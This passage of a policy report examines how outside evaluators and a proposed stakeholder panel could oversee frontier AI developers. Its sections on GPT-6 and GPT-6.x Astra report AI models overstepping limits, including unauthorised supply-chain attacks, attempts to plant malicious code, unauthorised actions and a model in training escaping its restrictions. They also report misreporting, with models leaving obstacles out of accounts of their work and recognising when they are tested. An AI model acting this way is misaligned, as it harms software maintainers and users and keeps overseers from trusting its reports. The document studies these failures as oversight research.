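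The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Two months later it accepted much less and called the pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House Accord but not Altman's promise. He thought the company had plausibly met the accord but not the promise, though he welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it.

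OpenAI's point about standards has some merit, and it may be sensible for a company to test its security arrangements before opening its message archive to outsiders. But Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and gave METR considerably more access a month earlier. OpenAI could also have said plainly that it was starting with less than Altman had promised, and when it expected to provide the rest. So far, OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

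GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had proposed a more demanding model in September. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and clear ways to escalate problems. Apollo's two reports in a four-month pilot would roughly match that frequency. But neither Apollo's nor Transluce's pilot is continuous, and a developer that knows when its evaluators will leave can postpone anything it doesn't want them to see.

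### The reports so far

By late November 2026 none of the embedded teams appeared to have published a report. METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but that work had begun before Amodei's pledge and was separate from the new programme. It still gives some idea of what to expect.

For one of the reports, METR interviewed employees and used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The researchers acknowledged uncertainty and some disagreement among themselves. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down and the company was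 preparing to sell shares to the public. The report is therefore reasonable evidence that METR can publish things a developer might prefer to present in its own way.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The concern about speeding up other developers is serious, and it doesn't arise with a cement or water company. But withholding that information also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions the concern justifies.

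McCandlish replied on the day of publication, said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and promised a report from Anthropic and new safety and security measures. He did not say that METR's findings had prompted those measures. Transluce's terms with OpenAI do not require the company to respond either. A board committee receives the full findings, but OpenAI need not tell the public which of them it accepts or what it will change.

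## How a stakeholder panel for a frontier AI developer could work

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the system its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what people intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* supports this with a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

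Both results can be correct, because the tests differed and AISI ran its own without OpenAI's standard safeguards. An evaluator can check either figure, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software needs to know whether "most aligned" covers the behaviour that could damage her project. A stakeholder panel could ask that on her behalf, along with whether OpenAI had justified the risks it accepted to the people who would bear them and whether it had acted on findings like AISI's.

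At present, developers mostly answer these questions themselves. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a public authority sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation. AI developers instead choose their own thresholds and apply them differently. They also rarely explain how they judge a model's total risk when it carries several risks that each seem acceptable.

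Frontier AI developers' written safety policies give outsiders few clear commitments to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many policies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. A company may do more in practice than its policy promises, but outsiders can hold it only to the written policy.

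The most detailed proposals for outside oversight do not call for a panel of affected people to fill this gap. Yoshino and Lemos, of Meta's Oversight Board, came closest when they urged AI companies to create an independent body like their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders could get deep access to a developer, but the outsiders it describes are expert auditors. Ziosi and colleagues list independent and diverse outside assessment as an unsolved problem and deliberately offer no solution. A stakeholder panel with some of an auditor's rights would therefore adapt these ideas in a way their writers have not endorsed.

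### Members and who appoints them

The developer could pick the members itself, which would be quickest but risks the kind of dispute that ended Google's council in 2019. It could instead hire a convener, as Sakhalin Energy did with IUCN, or let outside organisations fill particular seats. Combining the last two would probably work best, with the convener running the process and the organisations making the nominations.

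On a panel of twelve, for example, one seat each could go to a consumer body, a trade union federation, an association of hospitals, a civil liberties group and a foundation that supports open-source software. The developer's employees could elect two members, and two more could come from countries where many people use its models but the company has few staff. The last three seats could go to specialists in AI safety, computer security and auditing. One reason to include the open-source foundation is that, in AISI's simulations, Astra posted comments from fake accounts and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects.

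This method is slower, and the developer may get members it distrusts. The developer should be able to object to a nominee who has a conflict of interest or poses a security risk, provided it publishes the reason. DeepMind's veto over new reviewers had no such limits. A single term of about four years would remove the fear of not being reappointed, which can make members of French mission committees cautious.

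A panel of twelve cannot represent everyone a frontier model affects, and a union official may not know what a small business owner in Kenya thinks. The organisations that nominate members can at least question or replace them. The panel could also present its conclusions to a group of randomly chosen citizens once a year and publish any disagreement. Neither measure would make the panel democratic, and it shouldn't claim to speak for the public.

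### How much the panel should see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They give rough cost estimates, which they stress are uncertain.

| Level | Access and length | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months, with several versions of one system and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
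| 2. Moderate | Several months, with safety documents, decision records, incident reports and staff interviews | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with access to any system or decision and to relevant internal messages | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and records that reveal tampering | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

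Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible. Several work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would get more work if developers followed this advice, but the levels are useful whoever does the auditing.

At any of these levels, a panel would need less access than an auditor. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts a developer's information into four kinds: structural, such as safety policies; procedural, such as internal reports; operational, such as interviews and incident records; and technical, such as code and logs. Panel members could make good use of the first three kinds. For technical information, they could commission an evaluator and write its instructions,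 as DeepMind's reviewers did for their security audit.

The second level would suit a panel best because it includes decision records and interviews, which members could use to find out whether anyone had warned against a release and how managers had replied. The first level relies heavily on the company's own statements, so a panel with only that access could be misled as easily as Meta's Oversight Board was about cross-check.

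Panel members should also ask which of the developer's models no outsider has examined. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly approves a company's best-behaved product while a riskier internal model escapes attention. A list of all the developer's models, with the date and level of each one's last outside check, would help expose this problem, and members would need no technical training to see which models had not been checked.

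Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a developer refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields do. A panel could adopt the same rule, which would give the developer a reason to hand over documents even where no court could order it to.

### Secrets and security clearance

AI companies have good reason to worry about leaks. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. A panel of twelve part-time members would be an obvious target for further theft, because each member would have a laptop and another employer.

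Companies planning a merger face a similar problem and often solve it with a "clean team", a few people who see the confidential material but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Three panel members could do the same job at a developer. They would sign strict confidentiality terms, read documents at its offices on its equipment, and tell the other nine what they concluded and how strong the evidence was. Since the panel would never hold model weights or source code, a leak would be more likely to embarrass the company than to help a rival build a better model.

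Some evidence, for instance on biological weapons, may require government security clearance. This requirement is harder to reconcile with a broad membership, because export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A panel with members from four continents might have to send three Americans to read the most important file. The other members would then have to trust those three, and the panel should disclose this in its published report.

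Panel members could instead sign no confidentiality agreement, like DeepMind's reviewers, who were free to speak but learned nothing of Alphabet's plans. For a panel overseeing a frontier developer, a clean team is the better choice, as long as the panel keeps the right to publish its conclusions.

### Timing before training and release

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It launched Astra two days later. The company had warned earlier that this might happen, but a panel that waited for the announcement would have had almost no time to meet before the launch.

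A panel that met once a year would be even less useful because it would miss most major model releases, which come about every 110 days according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend timing checks according to how fast things change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, while a training run, release or serious incident would trigger a separate review.

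A panel could hold two full meetings a year and a short review whenever the developer plans a large training run, prepares a major release or wants to weaken its safety policy. Before training, the developer would tell the panel which test results would stop a release. Before the release, members could check whether the developer had kept to that standard or changed it after seeing the results. The English water groups often received the most important parts of a plan last, so the terms of reference should set deadlines for the developer to send documents.

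Developers will object that the panel's review slows them down while competitors carry on. The review could be limited to ten working days, with the release free to go ahead if the panel missed its deadline. The developer should also be able to fix an urgent security flaw without waiting for the panel. Ten days may still matter commercially, but OpenAI has since shown that it can wait seven weeks when its own tests go badly.

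### Money

One payment into an irrevocable trust could cover the panel's costs for five years. Several developers could also share a fund, so that no company paid its own panel directly, but these rivals would first have to agree on the terms. Brundage and colleagues treat outside payment as essential for their two highest levels of audit.

The leading developers could easily pay for a panel, though a start-up might struggle to. *Critical Friends* gave €3,000 as the highest usual fee for a meeting in 2007. At that rate per day, twelve members working 30 days a year would cost about €1.1 million. A small staff and one second-level audit could bring the total to around €3 million a year. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

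### Publication, replies and escalation

Panel members should write their own findings, under redaction terms like those between METR and Anthropic. The developer would get a few days to correct factual errors.

The developer would also have to respond to each recommendation. Meta's 60-day limit is reasonable for general advice, but a recommendation about a release needs an answer before the release. The panel, rather than the developer, should mark recommendations as implemented, and only after seeing evidence.

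If the developer doesn't answer, the panel would need another body to appeal to. A complaint to a board committee is easy to make and private, so it should usually come first. A regulator has more power, but only over matters covered by law. Courts are slow, though they can be useful if the panel's right to documents is in a contract that the convener can enforce. The French law on mission-driven companies lacks such a direct remedy.

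California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, may offer another way to enforce the panel's rights. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. If a developer wrote the panel's rights into its framework, withholding documents from the panel might count as a violation. This is untested, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not clearly define a violation.

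### Who inside the company could use the reports

At Anthropic, a panel's reports would naturally go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and elect some of its directors, and Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of the board over time. The trustees could use the reports when deciding whom to appoint. This would influence releases only slowly, but it could become more important as Anthropic sells shares to the public. The new investors may well press for faster growth, and the trustees will need information that doesn't come only from managers.

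OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is due to receive Transluce's full findings, can act faster. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. A stakeholder panel could tell the committee whether people outside the company would consider the remaining risk justified, which technical findings do not show. But the committee meets in private, so the panel would also need to publish its advice.

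Internal auditors are a third possible reader. They work for the company but report directly to the board, and companies have used them since the 1930s to check whether controls work. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an AI developer could combine its own head of audit with outside specialists. A panel could propose subjects for the yearly audit plan and read the results, so its members would not have to interview dozens of people themselves. Many developers would first have to build an internal audit function, or at least publicly commit to one, since seven of the twelve safety policies scored zero for involving internal audit.

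### A hypothetical test: the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used external tools unsafely. It had also become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

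No stakeholder panel was involved in this decision. The table shows what three hypothetical panels might have done. Each panel has all the rights of the one before it, plus additional ones.

| Panel's rights | What it could have seen | What it could have published | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on reports | Drafts of OpenAI's safety reports on released models | Questions about how GPT-6 Astra's scope test fits with AISI's results | Some of the wording and detail in those reports |
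| See documents | The failed tests, the standard for release and records of the decision | Which tests GPT-6.1 failed, and when OpenAI had set the standard | Possibly the standard for the next model |
| Delay a decision | The same documents, before OpenAI acted | Its reasons for asking for more time | The dates on which OpenAI restarted training and released the next model |

The panel with the weakest rights would have had almost nothing to read about GPT-6.1. Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, when they release a model, but OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. The previous model's report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has chapters on obeying restrictions and on deceptive interactions with users, and includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo. The panel could have asked for a plain explanation of why the company's scope test and AISI's simulations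 gave such different impressions. The explanation would have helped readers, but the panel would not have learned from it that the next model had problems.

A panel with access to documents could have learned much more. GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not identify them. Panel members could have named the evaluations or explained why secrecy was justified. They could also have checked whether OpenAI set "the bar" before seeing the results and whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway. Their report might have helped OpenAI too, since without one, outsiders must take the company's word that it shelved the model for safety reasons.

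The power to delay would have made no difference to GPT-6.1, because OpenAI itself stopped the release, but it could have mattered when the company restarted training. On 20 September another model, which OpenAI was training offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models and, by mid-November, had resumed training with internet access cut off. A panel could have asked why the run continued for so long after the alert before agreeing to the restart.

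#### What OpenAI released next

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Eight days before the release, it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports findings from the new model's system card. GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, more often left out obstacles they had met when describing their work. In early tests they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it, which makes good test results harder to trust.

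OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this without a panel. But leaving out obstacles looks a lot like the reporting problem that contributed to GPT-6.1's failure. The public accounts do not make clear whether GPT-6.2 passed the tests that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI applied a different standard. A panel with access to documents could have briefly explained which was the case.

A panel with the power to delay would have faced a harder choice. Developers wanted the new model, which cost them 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had strengthened its restrictions on cybersecurity requests. The panel could still reasonably have held the release for up to two weeks until OpenAI explained why the models left obstacles out of their accounts of their work, since users rely on those accounts when they delegate. Holding it until OpenAI had solved the problem would have been harder to defend,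 because nobody knew how long that would take.

Any power to delay a model should also cover its use inside the company. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour before expanding its internal use in Codex, the company's programming tool. A panel that could delay only the public release would have had no say in the earlier decision to expand internal use, which may well have been more important.

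### What the law requires, and where a panel would fit

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must supply a safety framework to the AI Office and decide who is responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate. The results of this check must go to the board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code lets companies decide how to organise the check. A panel could therefore comment on the results before they reach the board, but a company that relied on a panel instead of a proper check would probably struggle to show that it had done enough.

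California has gone further in regulating the auditors themselves. The governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Under AB 1405, from January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may carry out "covered" audits, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations.

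Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state could not expect industry to grade its own homework, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. But neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires an AI company to have an audit, so a company can still choose to assess itself. An audit may help a company in court, because SB 813 makes it relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

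Lawmakers had considered a stronger version. The software industry group BSA welcomed amendments in August that removed a planned state commission and the power to set minimum safety standards, but still called the remaining framework premature. California does require outside checks in one area, companion chatbots. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says a separate law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of their operators.

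A stakeholder panel could operate in California without becoming an auditor, since an opinion on whether a company has justified a risk is probably not a covered audit. The panel might qualify as an auditor if it checked compliance with SB 53 itself. An August text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, defines auditors to include academic institutions and nonprofits. But the independence rules exclude people who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. An elected employee who worked on safety would therefore have to sit out the audit, and so might anyone else with a financial or employment interest in the outcome. The panel would find it simpler to leave such audits to a registered auditor and read the report.

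That report could be useful to a panel because AB 1405 requires it to state the audit's limits, whether the company followed its internal safety standards and how the company will fix any deficiencies. Six months later, the panel could ask whether the company had made the fixes.

California may also consult stakeholders before any audit begins. SB 813 creates working groups to collect their views on AI safety standards, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Panel members who had seen how a developer made its decisions could give those groups specific information. The governor has ordered the state to examine whether approved auditors should work inside frontier developers, with recommendations due by 16 November.

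### Expertise and false reassurance

Most members of such a panel could not judge whether an evaluation was any good. They might accept a confident presentation without noticing that an important test was missing. Alastair McIntosh felt out of his depth on Lafarge's stakeholder panel when it discussed competition law, which is easier to follow than reinforcement learning.

The three specialists and a budget for outside evaluators would reduce this problem but not remove it. Some of the panel's work also requires less expertise. A hospital manager doesn't need to understand how a model works to ask what will happen to patients if somebody uses it to shut down the appointment system, or why the company thinks that risk is worth taking. She does need an honest estimate of how likely such an attack is, and it should come from someone the developer doesn't pay.

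A panel with weak rights is likely to give false reassurance. If an AI developer advertised its panel's scrutiny as BP did at Tangguh, many customers would assume the panel had tested the model.

The terms of reference could require each report to start by stating what the panel did not examine, and could bar the developer from using the panel's name in marketing. The panel's opinions should also expire, and its view of one model should not cover the model's successor. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. If the developer broke the terms, the members could resign together and publish their reasons, as most of Axon's AI ethics board did.

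These precautions would not be enough if the panel saw only draft reports. Such a panel could easily help the developer's reputation more than it improved safety, and good candidates should probably refuse to join it.

### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

Some researchers would prioritize other approaches over stakeholder panels. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, because he thinks a single regulator would adapt too slowly.

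Legislators have taken up versions of this idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes both schemes and objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, which gives a verifier that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient.

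The institute prefers compulsory liability insurance. Insurers have a better incentive than paid verifiers or panels because they lose their own money when they underestimate a risk. This gives them a strong reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for reckless behaviour.

Insurance works less well where nobody can make a claim. Insurers care about losses they may have to pay for, so they have little reason to worry about the gradual loss of trust in online information, a harm to which no court will assign a monetary value. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any policy would cover. Governments would also have to overcome some reluctance from insurers, who have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

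Licensed verifiers and insurers would probably do more than a stakeholder panel to prevent a serious accident, because they have technical staff and either a licence or capital to lose. A government that could fund only one of the three should not choose the panel. But a verifier checks a company against goals that others set, and an insurer estimates what an accident would cost. Neither has to ask the people an accident could harm whether they think the benefits justify the risk. Under Ball's proposal, those people might also lose the chance to sue the developer when a customer misused its model, which would strengthen their case for being heard before the developer releases it.
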